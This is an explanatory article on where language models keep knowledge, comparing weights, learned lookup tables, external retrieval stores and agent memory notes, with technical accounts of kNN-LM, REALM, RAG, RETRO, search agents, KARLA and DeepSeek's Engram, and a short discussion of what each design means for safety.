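# Retrieval-based and parametric language models, and what the choice means for AI safety

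## Where a language model's knowledge can be kept

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes an answer one token at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the predictions better. Most of that adjustment happens in pretraining, when a developer runs the model over a very large body of text and changes the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it pretrained a recent model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*).

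A model predicts text about the world better if it learns facts, so facts accumulate in its weights as a by-product of training, without anyone entering them. Weights are also called parameters, so researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up.

A model can also use facts supplied in its context window, which is the text it can read at once, including the user's question and any documents supplied with it. DeepSeek's model has a context window of up to a million tokens. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) counts the context window as working memory, a separate kind of memory alongside the weights and external storage. But the window holds material only while the model is working on it, so it is better thought of as a place where knowledge is used than as one where it is kept. Knowledge can be kept in four places, which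 differ a good deal in who has access to them.

| Place | Who can read it | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nobody directly; people question the model and infer | Whoever holds the weights | Slowly, through more training; faster but less safely, through editing |
| A learned lookup table | Nobody directly, though engineers can see which rows a phrase uses | Whoever holds the model | Without retraining, once someone has computed new rows |
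| An external store of text | Anyone with access to the store | Its keeper or, on the web, anyone who publishes | As soon as the search system takes in the new text |
| Notes the system writes for itself | The developer who stores them; users of consumer products may see only part | The system itself, and usually the developer or user | In the middle of a task; deletion can take longer |

### The four places

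**The weights.** A fact that a language model learned in training is hard to locate in its weights, even when the model is open and anyone can inspect them. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which is hard to find in the weights and hard to remove. Isabelle Augenstein's research group at the University of Copenhagen compared two ways of tracing a prediction to its origin, one by finding the responsible neurons (the network's small computing units) and the other by finding the responsible training examples. The two methods gave different explanations, as Augenstein (2025) reported in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. The group could also remove most of the neurons it examined without changing the predictions much. Even if a fact can be located, *From Parameters to Answers*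 (2026) points out that its location does not explain how the model gets to it from a question.

Only someone who holds a model's weights can change them. Further training is expensive. Editing a single fact directly is cheaper, but Augenstein warns of ripple effects, where the edit unintentionally alters other facts. The weights can also hold only a limited amount of knowledge. *KARLA* (2026) cites estimates of roughly two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, with uneven coverage of long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training data.

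A **learned lookup table** is a large table of trained vectors (lists of numbers) that the model reads a few rows at a time. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that much of language consists of fixed names and stock phrases. An ordinary model uses several layers of computation to piece together a familiar name each time it comes up. With a table, the last few tokens of the text select the rows directly, so the computer can identify them before the main calculation begins and fetch them from cheaper memory off the main processor.

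Released models already work this way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in its tables. In *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines*, Huang and Liu (2026) put the size of those tables at 203 gigabytes. The tables are normally held in a server's ordinary memory, but Huang and Liu read them from disk with little loss of speed. They describe related tables in the Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and LongCat models.

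The rows are as hard to interpret as any other weights, but they are easier to change in isolation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) revised 2,000 facts in a LongCat model by computing new rows and leaving everything else fixed. However, a row belongs to a short sequence of words and not to a fact, so every input that contains those words uses the same row, and correcting one fact can disturb another.

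**An external store.** The knowledge is kept as text or records outside the weights, and the model consults it while answering. The store might be a company's files, a copy of Wikipedia or the whole web. A component called the retriever picks which items the model will read. Many retrievers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so a computer can find passages related to a question even if they share few words with it. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system retrieves passages and places them in the model's input before it answers. A search agent is a model that decides for itself when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

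People can read such a store, correct its documents, and keep provenance, a record of which source a piece of information came from. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that updating the store requires no training. But if the store is the web, millions of strangers control its contents. Deleting a document also doesn't remove anything the model learned in pretraining, because most retrieval methods add outside text and leave parametric knowledge largely intact, as *Co-LMLM* (2026) notes.

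**Notes the system writes for itself.** An AI agent on a long job builds up partial plans, open files and working guesses. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), these disappear when the context window resets unless the agent has recorded them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes how its Claude models can keep such notes as plain files in a directory. Claude sends requests to create, edit or delete files, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. Claude automatically receives an instruction to view the directory before doing anything else. The developer can read every file, limit its size or set it to expire.

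Users of consumer products get a more limited view. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, people can review and correct a summary of what the chatbot remembers about them, but the summary is incomplete. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory drawn from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Notes also differ from an ordinary document store because often no person writes or approves them. ChatGPT has a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", that goes through a user's past conversations and picks out what seems useful. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for the system's factual recall, which rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves a noticeable share of errors in a record that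 the system will consult again. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a retriever, which only has to find things, from a memory, which also needs a policy for what to write down, what to do when two entries conflict and when to delete an entry.

### One question, answered two ways

Suppose someone asks a model which well-known band played its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. This question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models get facts wrong.

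A model with access only to its weights converts the question into tokens and passes them through its layers to produce a probability for every token that could come next. If training associated the club with the band strongly enough, the name "Oasis" is the most probable continuation. The model uses no documents when answering, so it has none to cite.

This can fail because the weights never stored the fact, or because they did and the question fails to elicit it. In both cases the model names some other band. Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish the two failures. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the original passage up to the missing name, could supply the name by completing the sentence or answering a question about it. They counted it as recallable in ordinary use if most of the model's answers were correct on each of four separate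 questions, two in each direction.

The strongest models in the study, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer straight away. Letting the models reason first reduced the failures to 11 or 12%. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-visited fifth of pages, but 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth.

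The direction of the question also mattered. A model that has read that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk may be able to say where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk, which is the form the question takes here. This difficulty disappeared when the researchers offered multiple-choice answers, which suggests that the link was already in the weights. These are fairly prominent facts from a source that developers probably favour in training, so the storage figures would likely be lower for topics such as local history or company records. If a fact changed after training, the model cannot recall the new version, however much it reasons.

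When a model with a retriever gets the same question, the retriever turns the question into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of the passages in the store and selects the closest few. The system adds those passages to the context window, and the model uses them to answer "Oasis", ideally citing the passage that supplied the name. A search agent would do something similar in several rounds, perhaps searching for the club first and then for the bands that played there.

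A retrieval-based model has more parts than a purely parametric one, so more can go wrong. The retriever may return irrelevant passages. Asai and colleagues note that retrieval systems can be misled by irrelevant text and can give answers that the retrieved text does not support. The model may also ignore the right passage because it conflicts with what is in the weights.

When Augenstein's group gave models altered passages, the models' answers changed most easily on facts that never change, such as the venue of a band's first concert. One might hope for the opposite, with models holding on to settled historical facts and deferring to outside text about things that change, such as the name of a current office-holder. It is less clear how often wrong passages change models' answers in practice. In later work with real search results, the group found that outright conflicts between passage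 and weights were rare, and that artificial test sets had exaggerated their importance.

A citation does not prove where an answer came from either, because a model could recall "Oasis" from its weights and then attach a page that happens to agree. A citation is faithful if the source influenced the answer, and a reader cannot confirm that just by checking that the page contains the name.

### The two disputes

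Researchers disagree about which design will dominate. Asai and colleagues argued in 2024 that models built around retrieval should replace purely parametric ones as the next generation, because they make fewer factual errors, are easier to check and update, and can be smaller. Calderon and colleagues lean toward parametric knowledge, which they regard as essential for fluency, speed and connecting facts across contexts. They would work on improving models' recall, since the best models have already stored nearly all the facts in their test.

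Most deployed systems already mix parametric and retrieval-based knowledge, so a forecast that treats them as a choice between two kinds of system is out of date. ChatGPT answers from its weights and can also draw on past conversations, files and web searches. Claude has parametric knowledge and a directory of notes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps about a quarter of its parameters in lookup tables and can also read a million tokens of outside text. The disagreement is about how much of the knowledge a system needs will be in its weights in five or ten years, and how much will be stored elsewhere. At one extreme, training continues to put everything into the weights, and search fills the gaps. At the other, developers keep facts out of the weights during pretraining, as the *Co-LMLM* project tries to do. This leaves a reasoning core, the part of a system that would remain if most factual knowledge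 were moved out of its weights. Nobody has yet shown how small such a core could be.

The other dispute is whether a shift in that direction would help or hurt safety. Those who think it would help argue that if a system's knowledge sat in a store that people could read, they could find and remove false or dangerous items. Han and colleagues rate external memory as offering the strongest support for provenance, permissions and records of deletion, and parametric memory as the weakest on auditing and deletion.

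The same openness also raises concerns. If people can correct a store, an attacker can also tamper with it, and notes that a system writes for itself can carry a mistake or a bad habit from one task into the next. External knowledge may also undercut data filtering, which removes chosen material from training data so that the model never learns it, because a model that can search the web may find the material there. Safety tests that leave out a model's tools can also mislead, since the model may be much more capable with them.

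Much depends on whether being able to read a system's store of knowledge is enough to understand the system. OpenAI cautions on its help page that the sources ChatGPT displays may not include every factor that shaped a response, and the weights that interpret the retrieved text are as opaque as before. Answering this question would not settle where developers will keep knowledge. They may move it out of the weights because it is cheaper, or keep it there because it is faster, whatever the effect on safety.

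## How models that retrieve text work

An external store can influence a language model's answer at several points. The most loosely integrated designs leave the model unchanged and use the store to adjust its predictions afterwards. More tightly integrated designs put retrieved text in the model's input or feed it into the network's internal layers. In the newest designs, the model writes its own queries.

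### Adjusting the prediction afterwards

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, needs no extra training. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) ran a trained language model once over a body of text. At every position, the system saved the embedding the model computed for the text so far, together with the next token. A store built from 103 million tokens of Wikipedia therefore has 103 million entries.

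When the model has to continue a new text, the system computes the embedding of the new context and finds the stored contexts closest to it (1,024 of them in the main experiments). Each of these neighbours counts as evidence for the token that followed it. A neighbour at distance $d$ gets a weight of $e^{-d}$, so close matches count for much more than distant ones, and the system rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then blends the resulting probabilities with the model's own:

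$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the store counts. A value of 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text.

In an invented example, the text so far reads "The first band to play at the Boardwalk was", and the model alone gives "Blur" a probability of 0.30 and "Oasis" 0.20. The system finds three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and their next words are "Oasis", "Blur" and "Oasis". Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so "Oasis" gets 76% of the total and "Blur" 24%. After blending, "Oasis" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.34 and "Blur" has 0.29, so "Oasis" is now the more likely next word, although the model's parameters haven't changed.

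Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The store reduced it from 18.65 to 16.12 on a standard Wikipedia test. Looking text up also worked better than training on it when a model trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 with a store of 3 billion, while the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. The store was less effective at adapting a model to new subject matter. Adding a store of books lowered a Wikipedia model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

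Khandelwal's team also examined the cases where the store helped most. They found many names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, and concluded that the method was particularly good for rare material. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues tested this systematically in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), using GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text chosen to contain many rare tokens. The store still improved overall perplexity, from 17.30 to 15.68, but the gain came from common tokens. When the correct token appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave it a lower probability than the model did by itself. Most of the rare tokens the model needed to predict were not among the neighbours.

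A rare fact may not involve a rare token, since an obscure person's birthplace can be a common word. But the result does undermine the simplest argument for expecting a store to help with long-tail facts, which is that it keeps a copy of every rare example, because a copy is useful only if the retriever finds it.

### Reading documents before predicting

Because kNN-LM consults its store after the network has finished its calculation, the model cannot reason about what the neighbours contain. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had the model read documents first. For an input $x$, a retriever gives each document $z$ a probability according to how well its embedding matches the input's. A second network reads the input and the document together and gives a probability for each possible answer $y$. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over documents:

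$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\; p(z \mid x)$$

In practice the sum covers only the few documents with the highest probability, since the rest contribute almost nothing.

In one of the examples, the model has to predict the missing word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, an earlier model without retrieval, gave the right word a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. When given a passage about another Fermat prime, REALM gave it a probability of practically 1. REALM's overall probability, summed over the eight retrieved candidates, was only 0.129 because most of them were less helpful.

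Nobody tells the retriever which documents are useful. It learns this from whether they improve the prediction, because each training step pushes a document's relevance score up or down in proportion to

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

The part in brackets is positive when the document makes the correct answer more likely than the retrieved documents do on average. For the Fermat passage it is 1/0.129 − 1, or about 6.8, so training would strongly raise that passage's retrieval score.

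This kind of training is awkward to run. The retriever searches about 13 million Wikipedia passages, and their embeddings go out of date whenever training changes the network that produces them. Guu and colleagues recomputed them about every 500 training steps. When they did this thirty times less often, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. They also had to stop the retriever from finding the passage a training sentence came from, because otherwise it would have learned to look for exact copies.

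The finished system had 330 million parameters and answered 40.4% of the Natural Questions test correctly. T5, a purely parametric model with 11 billion parameters, answered 34.5% correctly.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name RAG and avoided much of this expense. They left the document embeddings fixed and trained only the network that embeds the question, together with the model that writes the answer. REALM picked its answers out of a document, whereas RAG could write them freely. It came in two versions, which differ in where the sum over documents goes:

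$$\text{RAG-Sequence:}\quad p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

$$\text{RAG-Token:}\quad p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_i \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer once for each document and then adds up the results. RAG-Token combines the documents separately at each token, so different parts of an answer can come from different documents.

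Even in the original RAG system, a correct answer did not prove that the store had supplied it. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, it no longer depended much on either passage. Lewis and colleagues found that the writing model could complete the titles without any retrieval, so the passages were prompting it to produce titles already stored in its weights. RAG also correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions whose answers appeared in none of the retrieved passages.

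The stored text strongly affected the system's answers about facts that change. Lewis and colleagues asked their system about 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 ones. When the copy and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% or less.

Engineers now use the term RAG more loosely. The review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a default version in which the model reads all the passages at once, with no sum over documents. This version needs no special training, so it works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt. Many systems also combine embeddings with older keyword search, which is more reliable for rare names, identifiers and code.

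### Retrieval inside the network

In 2021 DeepMind built retrieval into the layers of the network itself. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, called their model RETRO. Its store held up to 1.75 trillion tokens, far too many for the kNN-LM method of saving an embedding for each one. By their estimate that method needs 15 terabytes for Wikipedia alone, whereas RETRO needs 215 gigabytes because it saves one embedding for each chunk of 64 tokens. It works as follows:

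1. The system divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and computes an embedding for each one with a fixed copy of BERT.
2. For each chunk it finds the most similar chunks in the store, two of them during training. It retrieves each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, which show how a similar text continued.
3. A small additional network, the encoder, converts the retrieved text into vectors, taking into account the chunk that prompted the search.
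4. While the main network predicts the next chunk, every third layer from the sixth onwards draws on those vectors through an operation called chunked cross-attention.

The operation takes the vector $h$ for the current token and a matrix $Y$ with one row for each retrieved token, and computes

$$\text{CA}(h, Y) = \text{softmax}(Y K Q^{\top} h)\, Y V$$

where $K$, $Q$ and $V$ are matrices that the model learns. The first part compares the current token with every retrieved token and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The second part uses those weights to mix the retrieved content, which the layer then adds to its own working. Each chunk uses the text that the system retrieved for the chunk before it, because the system cannot search for passages similar to a chunk that the model has not yet written. The first chunk gets no retrieved text at all.

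The largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion parameters. On most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test text, it predicted better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion). Retrieval did not improve its predictions on mathematics problems or Ubuntu chat logs, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the retrieved text was unhelpful there. On Natural Questions it scored 45.5%, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval, but another retrieval system, Fusion-in-Decoder, had reached 51.4%. The team could also add retrieval to an existing model by training less than a tenth of its weights.

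The models RETRO was compared with are all old now, so the figures are weak evidence of how it would compare with a current model. They mattered at the time because they suggested that a model with a large enough store could match one more than ten times its size.

On one Wikipedia test, RETRO's perplexity was 3.92, compared with 22.96 for the model without retrieval, partly because the store contained some of the test text. To see how much of the gain came from copying, Borgeaud and colleagues looked only at chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match. Retrieval still helped on these chunks, which they took as a sign that RETRO was doing more than copying.

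In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues examined individual tokens instead of whole chunks. They rebuilt RETRO at 425 million parameters and, for each test token, counted how many consecutive tokens ending with that one also appeared in the retrieved text. Retrieval reduced overall prediction error by 11%, and almost all of the improvement was on tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. Where five consecutive tokens matched, the error was 6% of the error on tokens with no overlap. Retrieval made predictions on tokens without overlap slightly worse on balance.

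This is good evidence against the idea that RETRO went beyond copying and combined retrieved text with information stored in its parameters. It is weaker evidence against using RETRO to look up facts. If the correct name is "Oasis" and a retrieved passage contains it, the model should copy it, and Norlund's method would count that success as overlap.

The replication was also small, with a store about 2.5% the size of the original. Norlund and colleagues lacked the resources to train a separate model without retrieval, so they switched retrieval off in the model they had. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) made the fairer comparison by training RETRO models and ordinary GPT models separately at several sizes, on the same schedule and with a corpus of 330 billion tokens. Its researchers consider retrieval by chunk one of the main reasons for RETRO's success,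 because it makes a store of trillions of tokens practical.

### Letting the model run the search

In all of these designs, an engineer decides when retrieval happens. RAG retrieves once per question, and RETRO retrieves after every 64 tokens, whether or not new text would help. Later pipelines added steps that rewrite the question, re-rank the results or repeat the search, but the engineer still set the rules in advance. In a search agent, the model makes those choices while it works on the question.

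Suppose someone asks a search agent which city Oasis played its first concert in. A typical run would go like this:

1. The model reasons about what it needs to know and writes a query, such as "Oasis first concert venue".
2. Software outside the model detects the query, pauses the model and runs the search.
3. The software adds the results to the context window, and the model resumes.
4. The model reads that the venue was the Boardwalk. If the results don't mention the city, it writes a second query about the club.
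5. Once it has found the city, it stops searching and writes its answer.

This loop may use the same retriever as a fixed pipeline. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents by what controls the search, so they don't count a system that searches several times on a fixed plan as an agent.

Developers first produced this behaviour with prompts and hand-written rules, but they increasingly train models to do it. Search-R1, one of the systems in the review, uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, searching as it chooses, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct answers. A reward for the final answer doesn't show which searches were useful, so a model that searched badly and then guessed correctly gets the same reward as one that searched well. HiPRAG, another system, tries to fix this by having the model answer again at each step and having a second model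 assess whether the search was necessary, but training then depends on the second model's judgement.

By late 2026 search agents had become the main focus of new research on retrieval, but they had not made fixed pipelines obsolete. Tang and colleagues recommend a single fixed pass when questions are simple and the documents are well organised, because it is cheaper and more predictable. They see agents as most useful when nobody can plan the search in advance, for example when each result determines what to look for next. In the agent systems they reviewed, engineers still build the document store beforehand, and the agent cannot reorganise it.

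It is also hard to tell how much better the agents are. Researchers test them almost entirely on six sets of questions drawn from public sources that are older than the models. A model may have memorised many of the answers, so part of its score may come from parametric knowledge rather than skill at searching.

### Training a model to look facts up

A search agent that has already memorised a fact may answer without searching. Some researchers have therefore changed the training to discourage memorisation.

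Ordinary training penalises a model for every token it fails to predict, including names and dates, so the model learns to store facts in its weights. Large Memory Language Models, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025 (also under the name "limited memory language models"), remove this penalty for facts the model can look up. According to *KARLA*, GPT-4o marks the facts in Wikipedia text, and these go into a database. A new model then trains from scratch on text that contains lookups and their results, but it isn't penalised for failing to predict the results. It learns when to look something up and what to look up.

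KARLA applies the same principle to models that already exist. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for tokens that came from the knowledge base and 1 for all others. In a sentence about where Oasis first played, the model would have to learn to produce the lookup, but the name "Boardwalk" would not count.

The team took Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on about 37,000 short paragraphs that GPT-5 mini had written from facts in YAGO, a public knowledge base. Each of 99 relations, such as a city's population, has its own special token. When the model writes one of these tokens followed by the name of a subject, software finds the matching fact and inserts it into the text. If there is no match, the software inserts a failure marker and the model relies on its weights instead. The team made one in ten lookups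 fail during training so that the model would learn to do this.

The results below are all from the KARLA team. PopQA consists of short questions about obscure subjects, and FActScore checks the individual claims in longer answers. "Facts in the prompt" means Qwen3 received the subject's entries from YAGO along with the question.

| System | Parameters | PopQA (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
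| Qwen3 alone | 0.6 billion | 16.4 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, facts in the prompt | 0.6 billion | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| KARLA | 0.6 billion | 78.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 alone | 8 billion | 27.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3, facts in the prompt | 8 billion | 58.7 | 58.2 |
| KARLA | 8 billion | 80.6 | 57.3 |
| Large Memory Language Model | 382 million | 52.0 | 23.9 |
| Large Memory Language Model | 774 million | 50.8 | 31.9 |

The smallest KARLA model did far better than a model thirteen times its size that relied only on its parameters. The knowledge base was responsible, since the small model's PopQA score fell to 17.7% when every lookup failed.

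The evidence that the special training beats putting the facts in the prompt is weaker. On longer answers, facts in the prompt did slightly better at three of the four model sizes. On PopQA, KARLA had a large lead, but it also received a short description of each subject and each result. Without the descriptions, the smallest model scored 56.0%, about the same as with facts in the prompt. The KARLA team think the descriptions help the model plan its lookups. The descriptions may also sometimes reveal the answer, as "French novelist" would for a question about someone's occupation.

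KARLA's advantage is more convincing when the store contradicts the weights. The team replaced the facts about 400 subjects with those of other subjects, so that Paris might get London's population, and asked questions about them. The 4-billion-parameter KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the same base model with the facts in its prompt. For the best-known subjects, where memorised facts are probably strongest, the gap was wider, with KARLA at 95.6% and the base model at 77.8%.

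The Large Memory Language Models scored lower, but the comparison is uneven because they were small models trained from scratch on Wikipedia, while KARLA was built on Qwen3, which had already learned from much more text. KARLA therefore still has memorised facts in its weights. Leaving the looked-up values out of the loss reduces the training pressure to memorise more, but doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

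Some of that knowledge helps the model choose what to look up. Population is an obvious thing to look up for a city, but the KARLA paper gives "9-hydroxyrisperidone" as an example where a sensible query is less obvious. A model with no knowledge of drugs would struggle to choose which relation to query.

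## How learned lookup tables work

In a learned lookup table, the last few tokens select the rows, so a lookup happens at every token, whether or not it is useful. A learned gate sets how much of the result to use. A KARLA model instead has to write a query before it can look anything up, and it needs some knowledge of the subject to write a good one.

DeepSeek calls its version Engram. Cheng and colleagues designed it to relieve a network's early layers of repetitive work. Their example is a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model's internal state at the word "Wales" represents a country. By layer 4 it represents the title, and it doesn't represent Diana herself until layer 6. Those words refer to the same person nearly every time, so a table could supply much of this information in one step.

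### From a phrase to a vector

Suppose a model has just read the words "at the Boardwalk", and that each word is one token. Engram then does the following:

1. It replaces each token with a simplified form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "the Boardwalk", and the last three, "at the Boardwalk", as two separate keys.
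3. It puts each key through eight hash functions. A hash function is a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns a sequence of tokens into a row number, always the same one for the same sequence.
4. It fetches the 16 rows and joins them end to end into one long vector.
5. The gate compares this vector with the model's internal state and scales it up or down.
6. A small filter mixes in the results from a few earlier tokens, and Engram adds the total to the internal state.

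Hashing is necessary because no table could have a row for every phrase. About 99,000 simplified tokens can form nearly 10 billion pairs and about a thousand trillion triples. Unrelated phrases therefore sometimes share a row. Using eight hash functions reduces this problem, since two phrases that collide under one function will rarely collide under the other seven.

The gate works as follows. Let $e$ be the joined vector and $h$ the internal state at the current token. Engram multiplies $e$ by two learned matrices to get $k = W_K e$ and $v = W_V e$, and then computes

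$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h)^{\top}\,\text{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the number of entries in the internal state (2,560 in the main experiments), and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate outputs $\alpha v$.

If we ignore any learned rescaling, the expression in brackets is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 51, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, while −0.05 gives 0.07. A slight agreement between the phrase and its context therefore lets most of the vector through.

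The model needs a check like this because the hash functions ignore everything before the last three tokens. "At the Boardwalk" might refer to a music club or a seaside promenade, and the model reads the same 16 rows in both cases. The gate can reduce the whole vector if it fits the context badly, but it cannot select one meaning. DeepSeek's network helps a little by carrying four parallel streams of internal state, each with its own gate, so one stream can take more of the vector than another. The rest of the network still has to determine which meaning applies and which of the many facts associated with the Boardwalk are relevant to the question.

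The table's position in the network also matters. Cheng and colleagues tried a single table at each layer of a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters, and the second layer was best. At the first layer the gate has almost no context, and at later layers the network has already combined the words of the phrase. The validation loss, or prediction error on text held out from training, was 1.808 without a table and 1.770 with one at layer 2. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 reduced it slightly further, to 1.768.

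In a 27-billion-parameter model, the gates opened widest at the ends of familiar names and phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", as expected from the design. However, Cheng and colleagues chose to show the gates with the clearest patterns, and they note that some of the others were not interpretable.

### Dividing a budget between experts and a table

Most large models already use another method to grow without a matching increase in computation. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The experts that aren't picked require no computation for that token. The model DeepSeek used for comparison had 72 such experts in a layer and ran six of them for each token, plus two that always ran.

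The experts that do run still have to compute their output, repeating the same multiplications every time a familiar name comes up. A table instead returns numbers fixed during training. The router also chooses experts based on the model's internal state, which isn't available until the calculation reaches that layer. A table's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can work them out in advance.

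Experts and table rows both take up parameters, and a developer with a fixed number of parameters has to choose between them. Cheng and colleagues varied the split while holding constant both the total number of parameters and the number active on each token. If $P_{\text{sparse}}$ is the number of inactive parameters and $\rho$ is the share that goes to experts, then

$$P_{\text{experts}} = \rho\,P_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad P_{\text{table}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{sparse}}$$

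They did this for models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, and both times the loss followed a U-shaped curve as the table's share of the inactive parameters grew. The larger model's loss was 1.7248 with experts alone, fell to 1.7109 when the table got about a fifth of the inactive parameters, and then rose again. The best share was 20 to 25% at both sizes. Even with 60% of the inactive parameters in the table, the model did about as well as with experts alone.

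The improvement is small, equivalent to about 1.4% lower perplexity, and results from two model sizes below 10 billion parameters are weak evidence of what much larger models need. Beyond a certain point, replacing more experts with table rows makes the model worse, because a table cannot do the calculation that depends on context. This limit is more informative than the small improvement about how far knowledge can move out of the main network.

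The results differ when the table is added to the network rather than used as a replacement. When researchers left a 3-billion-parameter network unchanged and attached larger and larger tables, up to about 13 billion parameters, the error kept falling.

They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. All three models in this comparison use 3.8 billion parameters per token. The second has 55 experts per layer instead of 72, to make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters, and the third has a table of 18.5 billion.

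| Test (score, %) | Experts only, 27 billion | With table, 27 billion | With larger table, 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

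At equal size, a model with a lookup table beat an experts-only model by more on reasoning than on trivia, and the two were almost even on obscure subjects, though a table might seem most useful for recalling facts. The reason may be that a fact takes up about as many parameters in a table as in an expert, so swapping one for the other moves knowledge around without making much more room for it. The table does hold a lot of factual knowledge, since recall collapsed when the researchers switched it off, but the experts-only model had evidently stored nearly as much without a table.

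Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the early layers having less work to do. The internal state at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without it, as if the network had become deeper. Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, also seems to have more capacity left for distant text. On a test of finding several items hidden in a long document, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%, even when the researchers stopped pretraining early so that both models had the same loss.

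These training runs are small by current standards, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on about 170 times as many tokens. The 40-billion-parameter model also did worse than the 27-billion-parameter one on a few tests, including HumanEval, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to too little training. Two large developers have put such tables into released models, which is better evidence that the benefit holds at larger scale.

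### Keeping the table in cheaper memory

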